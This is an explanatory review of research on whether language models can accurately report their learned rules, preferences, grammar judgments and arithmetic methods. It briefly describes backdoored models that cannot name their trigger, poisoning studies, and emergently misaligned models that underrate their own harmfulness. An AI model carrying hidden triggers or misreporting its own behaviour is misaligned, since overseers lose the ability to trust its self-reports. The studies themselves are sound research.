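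A coin experiment shows how hard it can be to decide what a correct report is. The researchers trained models on coin flips in which some coins landed heads 80 percent of the time. The models predicted heads for those coins more than 90 percent of the time. If such a model says "80 percent", it describes the training examples correctly but misdescribes its own behavior. The information criterion requires comparing the answer with the behavior. When the researchers did that, GPT-3.5's scores on the open question fell and GPT-4's rose, so they couldn't tell whether the models were reporting what they had learned.

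When asked directly whether a coin's bias was 70 or 80 percent, the models were not very accurate. But models trained on the 80 percent coins gave a higher probability to the answer "80" than models trained on the 70 percent coins. The difference was consistent enough for the researchers to tell which coins a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. The models contained usable information that their answers mostly didn't show. Experimenters can't measure probabilities like these in people, so this test is more sensitive than the ones psychologists have had.

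*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder test in which two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, were trained to solve four tasks without writing out any reasoning. In one task, the prompt contains a table that matches Greek letters to numbers and another that matches numbers to colors. The model sees two letters and has to name a color. If alpha is 9 and delta is 4, the answer is the color matched to 5, because the hidden rule is to subtract. The tables change every time, so a model can't succeed by memorizing colors, and a correct explanation has to mention subtraction.

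The models generally couldn't explain what they had learned and made up rules instead. The one exception was the easiest task, sorting numbers into increasing order, and even there the explanations were unreliable. The authors suspect the models were only guessing the most obvious rule. Another version of the table task, in which the hidden rule was to add, supports this suspicion. The trained model often stated that rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before training.

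This test has its own problems with sensitivity. After long training on chess puzzles, the models tended to answer any question about chess with a move, so they had partly lost the ability to discuss it. The models may also have learned less of a rule than it seemed. A model that had learned to sort lists was noticeably worse at inserting a new number into an already ordered list, so "put the numbers in increasing order" may overstate what it had learned.

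Llama and gpt-oss-20b were trained to play an invented board game while reasoning in writing, to test whether this would help them explain the skill. In the game, a piece can capture only from certain squares. Both models learned to play, but their written reasoning was incoherent or unreadable, and neither could state the rules. Llama made some up, and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know the game, as it had before training.

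### Why it matters where the rule is

A model can fairly easily report a rule it learned from the prompt because the examples are still there to check. It can propose a rule, compare it with the examples and try another. The rule it states can be correct even if it used some other method to label the strings. A correct statement therefore shows that the model is good at finding patterns in text, whether or not it labelled the text itself.

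When a model has learned a rule in its weights, it has no examples to consult. It has only many small weight changes, which training kept because they improved its answers to one type of question. The model can state the rule only if those changes also affect how it answers a quite different question. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this could fail because fine-tuning may do little more than add a final step that turns the network's existing activity into the label True or False. Such a step would work well for labelling without influencing what the model writes about the rule.

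A function's name may help connect what a model does with the rule it states. The random name appears in both the training examples and the question about the function, so the model can attach what it learns to the name. To test whether a name was necessary, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a mixture of two functions without naming either. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but were poor at picking the two functions from a list, though better than chance.

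Familiarity may help too. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that a model can easily describe a habit that fits a recognizable kind of person, such as someone who likes risk. Seeing two Greek letters and subtracting their numbers doesn't fit any such kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats describing a trained habit and defining a trained function as examples of a single ability to find patterns across many training examples. If the commenter is right, a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

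Models may not always find it easier to report a rule when they learn it from examples in the prompt. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, it did worse overall on their questions than the fine-tuned model. But they didn't let it reason in writing, they didn't try to improve the prompt, and the fine-tuned model had seen far more examples.

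Rules learned in the weights are still the better test of self-knowledge. However, a correct definition could be a case of causal bypassing, if training produced the definition separately from the ability to compute the function.

### How much of a preference fits into words

The rules in all these tests fit in a sentence, but most of what models learn probably doesn't. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's taste can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had judged them, such as jokes with their upvotes, accepted and rejected conference papers, and merged and rejected code changes.

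They predicted these judgments in three ways. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a model trained on the texts and judgments, which also received the scores from the checks and criteria. The second predictor's improvement over the first reflects preferences that people can articulate but a program can't verify. Any further improvement from the third is the articulability gap, the part that nobody has put into words.

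The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so they calculated the articulable share like this:

articulable share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, those scores are gains of 0.165 and 0.292, so the articulable share is about 57 percent and the gap is about 43 percent.

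The share was at least 85 percent overall in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, although the gap reached 26 percent on some mathematical tasks and 28 percent on some coding tasks. The gaps were largest in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34 to 39 percent. Spangher and colleagues expected humor to be among the hardest fields, but written criteria captured about 85 percent of what could be predicted about upvotes for jokes. Programs accounted for only about a third of what the written criteria could explain about humor.

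A gap like this could simply mean that the researchers hadn't thought of the right criteria. They had several algorithms propose criteria in repeated rounds, and estimated what further rounds would add from how often the proposals were new:

value still to be found ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the improvement from the last round, and μ is the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further rounds should add at most 0.004 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.001. For the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. The formula assumes that the algorithms find the most valuable criteria first, so the estimated limit could be too low if they miss an important one.

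The trained model might also have learned cues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a story. This would violate the information criterion, so the researchers worked to find and remove such shortcuts. After allowing for them, they estimated the gap for short stories at 34 to 43 percent.

This is the most serious attempt at a sensitive test among these studies, but it doesn't show that the remainder can't be put into words. Two people who looked at texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, such as a twist at the end or an original idea. A judge who sees only one story can't tell whether its idea is original, while the trained model has read thousands of others. So some of the gap may come from what the judge doesn't know about the field, however well the criteria are worded. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out some other explanations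 of the gap.

They also didn't ask the trained model to explain its preferences. Other models wrote the criteria after studying the texts and people's judgments. If those criteria are close to the best anyone could write, they set a rough upper limit on how much a faithful explanation from the trained model could convey. For short stories, that limit might be about two thirds of the model's taste, even if the model had perfect insight into it.

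### Stating a rule without following it

Models can also state a procedure correctly and fail to carry it out, like the stupid chess player in Ryle's example. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Both said 9.11 was greater. But when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, both correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and got the answer right.

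Zhang attributes the mismatch between what models state and what they do to their design. They learn descriptions of a procedure and examples of its use as separate patterns, with nothing to make one guide the other. This resembles Anthropic's guess about why Claude describes carrying the 1. Zhang's prediction that the problem will persist in larger models of the same design is much less convincing. Claude got the comparison right when it wrote out the steps, so it could follow its own instructions, but it didn't use them when it answered directly.

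Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, found a similar gap in economic problems about two firms that choose locations along a street and then set prices. On three of the questions, a grader marked separately whether the model identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly. GPT-4.1-mini often identified the principle but applied it correctly in only one of 135 answers. The marking must have been strict, since the model's answers to the same questions averaged nearly 6 out of 10 without special prompting.

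GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, initially had the same gap. The gap disappeared when the prompt made the model state its principles, derive predictions from them, and then decide. The same prompt didn't help GPT-4.1-mini. The result comes from only three questions, but it counts against the idea that the gap is built into all such models.

A model's correct statement of a rule is therefore poor evidence about its behavior unless someone has also checked what it does. If Zhang had asked only how to compare decimals, both models would have looked competent. ArticulateRules checks behavior too, counting a model's explanation only if the model first classifies strings correctly.

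## Reports on tendencies instilled by fine-tuning

The best evidence that models can describe what they have learned comes from experiments on preferences and habits. Researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without naming it. They then ask the model about itself in a new conversation that contains none of the examples. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) uses the term "behavioral self-awareness", which implies nothing about consciousness, for a model's ability to answer such questions correctly.

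In this design, the model can't look back at its own choices, and the training examples contain no description for it to repeat. If it answers correctly more often after fine-tuning than before, fine-tuning must have changed what it says about itself as well as what it does, though how this happens is disputed.

### Tendencies that fit in a few words

In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", it answered "Risk-seeking" (quoted in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). Another model had learned to write code with security holes, and according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) it could state "The code I write is insecure". A third experiment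 used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word without saying the word itself or revealing what it is trying to do.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Many of their questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", called for a one-word answer. For the game, they also asked for a dictionary definition of the secret word or a movie title containing it. After ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter, the models described their tendency correctly in all of their answers about risk and 82 percent of their answers about code. In the game, they did so in 72 percent of answers for the secret word "ring" and 68 percent for "spring".

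Models are worse at reporting a tendency that appears only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. These models had some ability to report that they had a backdoor, but they couldn't say what the trigger was.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) attributes this failure mainly to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a connection in one direction often can't use it in the other. The training examples go from the trigger to the behavior, but answering "What sets this off?" requires going from the behavior to the trigger. Adding reversed examples to the training data did not reliably fix this in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

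*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports even less success with a backdoor for risk-taking. The model, Gemma 3 12B, responded correctly to the trigger in nearly every new case, but when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than before training.

### A hundred characters with exact preferences

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse description, and a model asked whether it favors risk or safety has an even chance of guessing correctly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing condos and Thor choosing refrigerators. Atkinson and colleagues later adapted this design for Prometheus's hotel choices.

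As with the hotels, each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth has the weights below and is comparing two condos, with each attribute rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36 | 16 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −56 | −16 |
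| Walkability | 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 16 |
| Natural light | 60 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 | 36 |
| Quiet | −10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −3 | −9 |
| Total | | | | 35 | 43 |

Macbeth chooses condo B. Most people would probably prefer A, which is larger and brighter, but he dislikes high ceilings enough to turn it down. The models saw 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all, but did not see the weights or the totals.

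Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were actually using. To get the models' own reports of these weights, they presented ten more choices per character, each in a separate conversation. They told the model not to reveal its decision but to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and then averaged the ten answers.

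In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models further on accurate reports of the weights for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. A third experiment tested preferences that the models already had. It used 100 new characters with new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what these characters would like. The table shows the correlations from all three experiments.

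| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original models and the same weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences: reports and weights in use | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

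The original models' scores show that common sense can't explain the reports in the first experiment. Singh and colleagues, who doubt that language models introspect, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field.

It is less clear that the models knew the weights as quantities. Imagine a model that knows only whether a character likes or dislikes each attribute, and reports 50 for every like and −50 for every dislike. If it gets a share p of these right, and its mistakes are no more common for small weights than for large ones, the expected correlation with randomly drawn weights is

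correlation = (2p − 1) × 0.87

The 0.87 is the weights' average size, 50, divided by their standard deviation, 57.7. Getting 81 percent of the likes and dislikes right would give a correlation of 0.54, and 93 percent would give 0.75. The correlations therefore don't show whether GPT-4o knew more than the likes and dislikes, and Plunkett and colleagues' description of the reports as "accurate, quantitative" is somewhat generous.

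Training may have improved the reports without improving the model's self-knowledge. The question is how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute, so a model that gave high ceilings a large negative weight could reasonably answer 80 instead of −80. Examples of accurate reports would teach it to use the minus sign. If that happened, the original question was not sensitive enough, and 0.54 is too low an estimate of what GPT-4o could report.

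The third experiment is important because people mostly want to know about traits that a researcher has not just trained into a model. But unlike random weights, the models' existing preferences presumably reflect what most people like, so a model could report them fairly well by describing most people. Further training may have made it better at expressing common sense in numbers. A useful control would be to have a different model guess the same weights.

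### One vector is enough

The fine-tuning that produces these reports can be remarkably simple. Part of each layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights W. An adapter adds a correction to the result. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can point. A rank-1 adapter consists of two lists of numbers, a and b, and its correction is

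correction = b × (a · x)

Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only shift the network's activity along the direction b by an amount that depends on the input. A steering vector is simpler still, because it adds the same list of numbers every time.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on risky or safe choices is nearly equivalent to adding a steering vector, even when the adapter can make much more complex changes. They trained a rank-64 adapter and recorded what it added to the network's activity at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line.

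They also looked up which words the vector most directly promoted in a model that had learned to choose safely. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering", and Chinese and Kannada words for reducing, along with "clarinet". They suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk or caution, and that fine-tuning simply shifts its activity toward that concept.

In November 2025, Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to insecure code and Make Me Say. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained tendency.

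| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. Adding the risk vector produced the right answer about code only 18 to 22 percent of the time, and the code vectors did even worse on risk. So fine-tuning doesn't seem to switch on a general ability in the model to observe itself.

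Lindsey thinks the steering-vector result suggests that models know their tendencies at least partly through an introspective mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says more cautiously that the mechanisms behind this knowledge may be related to those that let models detect an artificially added concept.

A simpler explanation is that a vector pushing the model toward the concept of risk could make it choose gambles and also say "risk" when asked what it prefers, without having to notice anything about its choices. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett give the example that adding a vector for bread may make a model report thoughts of bread just because the vector makes it talk about bread. Make Me Say fits this explanation well, because a push toward "ring" would help the model lead conversations toward rings and also make it answer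 "ring" when asked for the secret word.

Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues say the same about their weights, and take no position on whether their models introspected. For simple tendencies, the steering-vector results favor this reading and suggest that both effects come from a single change to the network. They make it less likely that the model learned separate lessons about how to choose and how to describe its choices, because a single vector has little capacity to encode both.

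Whether this counts as causal bypassing depends on which internal state the report is supposed to describe. If it describes the push toward risk, the report depends on that push, and removing the vector would remove both the tendency and the report. If it describes the process of weighing up a gamble, the report may bypass that process. The decision weights need a more complicated explanation, since one constant push can't make Macbeth dislike high ceilings and also give 99 other characters their own preferences.

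### When behavior and description come apart

If a single representation of risk governed both what a model does and what it says about itself, changing one should change the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models without fine-tuning them. They built some steering vectors from the models' decisions, by comparing the models' activity when they took more risk with their activity when they took less, and others from descriptions of people who like or avoid risk. They added each vector while the model played two gambling games and, separately, while it answered personality and risk questionnaires.

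An effect counted only if it was at least 3.5 times as large as the typical variation in the effects of random vectors. In units of that variation, vectors from the models' own choices had a median effect of 42 on behavior but only 1.8 on the questionnaires. Vectors from descriptions of risk-takers had the opposite pattern, with 0.7 on behavior and 6.6 on the questionnaires.

Vectors built from explicit instructions to take risks in a game affected both. But only 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed components related to surface features of the task, such as words for large quantities.

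Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that shifted a model's behavior with one that shifted its self-description. The combination moved behavior and self-description in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the self-description vector, behavior and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. For example, a model could take more risks while describing itself as more cautious.

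This weakens the argument from the steering-vector results, because one vector can contain two largely unrelated parts. Still, it would be odd if training on choices alone added the part that changes self-description, since that training never rewards it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. Their vectors also came from comparing activity rather than from training, so they may differ from trained vectors.

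Further fine-tuning can also separate a model's description of itself from its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both of which are known to make models harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' worst responses to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for example on how harmful they were. Across 15 versions of the models, the more harmful ones tended to rate themselves as more harmful (rank correlation 0.79).

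After training on wrong trivia answers, the models had an average harmfulness score of 0.71 and rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, on scales from 0 to 1. Retraining on correct answers lowered the harmfulness score to 0.43, but the self-rating fell further, to 0.14. The largest model became almost harmless again, while the two smaller ones rated themselves as much less harmful than they were.

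One explanation is that a model trained to give wrong answers also says it is harmful when asked, because that used to be the wrong answer, and the statement happens to be true while the model is harmful. Training on correct answers would make the model say it is harmless again, even if some of the harmful behavior remained. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that models may learn to describe themselves as misaligned without introspective reasoning, but they consider self-reports a useful warning signal alongside tests of behavior.

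The decision-weight experiments provide better evidence of a connection. Atkinson and colleagues' main model learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences, so a model can learn a tendency without being able to describe it. To find out what makes this ability appear, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that normally couldn't report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was zero or negative.

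They suggest that the network has to store a preference early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. Sherburn and colleagues similarly guessed that fine-tuning might add little more than a final step that produces a label. Wang and colleagues found a comparable effect with the function 3x + 2, which the model could describe when it had an adapter in a single early layer but almost never when it had adapters in every layer.

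In another test, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for choosing, and measured how much of its effect on reporting returned. They also did the reverse. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect, which is good evidence that choosing and reporting shared weights. But the researchers had built all the accurate models on a version with more training, which could explain some of the difference. Among the 100 characters in a single model, the link between shared weights and accurate reports was weak (a correlation of 0.20).

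### Few factors and ordinary words

All the tendencies that models have reported well in these experiments are easy to describe. Risk-taking and insecure code are each a single familiar concept. The prompt names all five factors in Macbeth's preferences, so the model only has to fill in the numbers and doesn't have to discover which factors matter or find words for them.

The factors also contribute independently. If Macbeth liked natural light only in large condos, a weight for light and a weight for size would not describe his taste. Five factors form 10 pairs that could interact, and 50 factors form 1,225. A model would need to report the important interactions, and these experiments don't test whether it can.

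This simplicity makes the models' success easier to explain. If fine-tuning works by pushing a model toward a concept it already has and can name, the model should be much less able to describe a skill for which no such concept exists. One example is the model that learned to subtract numbers assigned to Greek letters but couldn't state the rule. Claude's method of adding is probably another, since few people, if any, have described adding that way.

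A model's everyday preferences may also be too varied to summarize well. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured whether a model's description of itself helps another model make the same choices on 110 questions. Descriptions of ordinary preferences barely helped, with an estimated gain of less than 0.01, compared with 0.097 when the text listed the model's answers. But when a model's preferences came from an explicit policy, its self-description let another model reproduce the policy's pattern of choices almost as well as the policy text did. The study doesn't isolate the reason for the difference, but preferences that came from a short text may be easier to describe in one.

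Even a perfect report in these experiments would describe only the criteria a model uses to make decisions, whereas Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 is a claim about the process that produces the answer.

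## Answers checked against a model's own probabilities and circuits

Experimenters who fine-tune a preference into a model know what it should have learned. Nobody has a comparable record for skills learned in pre-training, but researchers can check a model's answers about grammar and addition against the model itself. For grammar, they compare its answers with the probabilities it gives to sentences. For addition, they trace which parts of the network produce the digits and compare its answers with what they find.

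### What a model would write and what it says is correct

A language model gives a probability to each successive token in a sentence, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. A low probability doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical, because the sentence may just be long or contain rare words. Linguists therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

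Suppose that after "Every child", a model gives "has" a probability of 4 percent and "have" a probability of 0.1 percent, and that it gives the rest of the sentence the same probability either way. The first sentence is then 40 times as probable as the second. Researchers usually work with logarithms:

direct score = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Here the direct score is log 40, or about 3.7. A positive score means the model favors the first sentence. The score reflects only what the model would be likely to write, since nobody has asked it about grammar.

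Asking a model whether "Every child have studied" is a good English sentence is a different test from measuring the probabilities it assigns to words. The model may have learned the right pattern and still misinterpret the question or fail to connect the pattern with the answer "no". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in six early models. For example, they could measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or put the same phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

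The models' answers did not match their direct probabilities. The probabilities usually identified the correct option at least as well as the answers did. The mismatch tended to grow as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

This mattered because linguists had been drawing conclusions from models' answers. One group asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with unusual constructions and concluded that it showed "a critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". Hu and Levy argue that wrong answers can't establish this, since a model may have learned a pattern it can't report. In Shanks and St. John's terms, the question may not be sensitive enough.

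### Comparing a model with its near twin

Later models answer such questions much better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. They calculated the direct score for each pair and compared it with a score taken from the models' answers. In one version, they showed a model both sentences, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Some models may favor "1" whatever it stands for, so the researchers asked again with the sentences in the opposite order and averaged the results:

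prompted score = ½ × [log(P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)) in one order + the same in the other order]

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 percent when the grammatical sentence comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. The prompted score is then (log 4 + log 1.5)/2, or about 0.9.

All the models beat chance on both measures. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by the direct measure, and the larger ones did better when asked. But the two measures often gave different answers for the same model. Song and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree, and found a kappa of about 0.25. If both methods were right 90 percent of the time, they would agree on 82 percent of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 86.5 percent.

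A model's answers could still depend noisily on its own probabilities. To test this, Song and colleagues checked whether the answers matched the model's own probabilities better than they matched another model's. This could happen without privileged access, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. The most informative comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model, and the 21 models included versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

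The researchers kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right can't distinguish one model from another. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of its twin and of other models in the same family about as well as they predicted its own. The correlation was significantly lower, by 0.03, only for unrelated models. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

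Grammar judgments might be unusually hard to introspect about, so Song and colleagues also asked models which of two words better continued a text, which is closer to what the probabilities measure. Some texts came from Wikipedia and the news. Others were nonsense sentences or random words, which have no correct continuation that could make all the models agree. Again, no model had an advantage in predicting itself.

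Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger, closed models might do better. The comparison with near twins also has a statistical weakness. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, but so noisily that the two correlate at 0.20, and the twins' probabilities correlate with each other at 0.95, then the model's answers should correlate with its twin's probabilities at 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The difference between 0.20 and 0.19 would be almost impossible to detect.

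Unrelated models provide a better test of this possibility. If their probabilities correlated with the model's own at 0.60, the model's answers should correlate with theirs at only 0.12, a drop of 0.08. The actual drop was 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, and in some comparisons slightly worse. The study is therefore evidence against strong privileged access to these probabilities, but it can't rule out a weak form.

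### Which measure shows what the model knows?

Song and colleagues conclude that models use real knowledge to answer questions about grammar, but that this explicit knowledge is distinct from the implicit knowledge they use to produce sentences. If they are right, a model's answer that a sentence is ungrammatical can be correct without describing how the model writes.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, argues that even if the two kinds of knowledge are separate, neither has to be the true measure of what a model knows. The study tested 17 models on 282 minimal pairs that differ in emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. All the models' probabilities favored the right sentence more often than chance. When asked to choose,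 small models did worse than their probabilities would suggest, as in earlier studies, but several larger ones did far better.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasize words without being prompted, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between their probabilities is unreliable. A model that sees the two sentences side by side doesn't have this problem. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to produce. Both measures got worse, but the probability measure generally declined more.

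Pasternak compares the probabilities to producing language and the answers to comprehending it. The comparison is loose, but it fits the fact that people understand constructions they would never use. So when a model's answers and probabilities disagree, the answers are not always wrong. A sentence can be improbable because the model has learned that it is wrong, or because the model doesn't write that way. Even an accurate judgment about a sentence may not describe the model's own habits, so finding out how a model writes still requires looking at what it writes.

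### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A probability shows which answer a model favors, but not how the model reached it. Anthropic's researchers tried to trace the steps of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model now several generations old. Their method breaks the network's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something a person can describe, such as a number that ends in 6. It then estimates how strongly the features affect one another and the answer.

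For 36 + 59, the researchers found two main paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they favor 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. In effect, the last digit corrects a rough estimate that is off by up to four in either direction.

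A child who has learned column addition also uses a memorized fact about 6 and 9, but the child gets 15, writes down the 5, and adds the 1 to 3 and 5. The two paths have no carrying step. They don't need one because the rough estimate uses the size of both numbers, so it already puts the sum in the nineties.

The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features in each. Without the "6 plus 9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it had lost the last digit but kept the rough size. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

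The researchers also found the "6 plus 9" features active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For the journal *Polymer*, the publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. The features were active when the model predicted that year in a citation. When they replaced these features with the ones for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. One component therefore contributes to predictions for many different inputs, roughly as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires.

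The researchers also traced the sum in the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1, and found the same two paths. So the model had not used the school method in that conversation either, and its description was wrong.

Anthropic's guess that the model learned the skill and the explanation from different material is plausible, though one example can't establish it. The researchers' question is also slightly ambiguous, because a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" may accept any valid method, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95. But the model described this as the method it had used, which was incorrect.

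### Do other models carry the 1?

Researchers have described addition in other models in several ways that are not fully consistent with one another. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, shaped like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring can represent its size, while its angle repeats at regular intervals. They propose that the models add by combining these angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On a dial marked 0 to 9, turning the hand six marks from 0 and then nine more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. This is compatible with the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since the angle can supply the last digit and the position along the spring can supply the rough size.

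Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, instead found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in several open models. In one example, while a model was computing 347 + 231, they replaced the activity of its units group with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. This changed only the last digit of the answer, from 578 to 573. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51 percent of sums when they targeted the units and 33 percent when they targeted the tens.

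None of these sums involved a carry. In a further test, the researchers took the units group's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, and swapped it into a sum whose answer was 578. If the units group also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. After the swap, the model mostly favored 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

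Their digit groups may overlap with Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough path. One neuron in the hundreds group responded to results between 900 and 999. A researcher could describe it as detecting either a hundreds digit of 9 or a rough size. These descriptions are particularly hard to tell apart for sums without carries.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the carry itself in a harder task. They had Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, add three ten-digit numbers. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a quantity they call the carry potential:

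carry potential = (sum of the next column to the right) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651.

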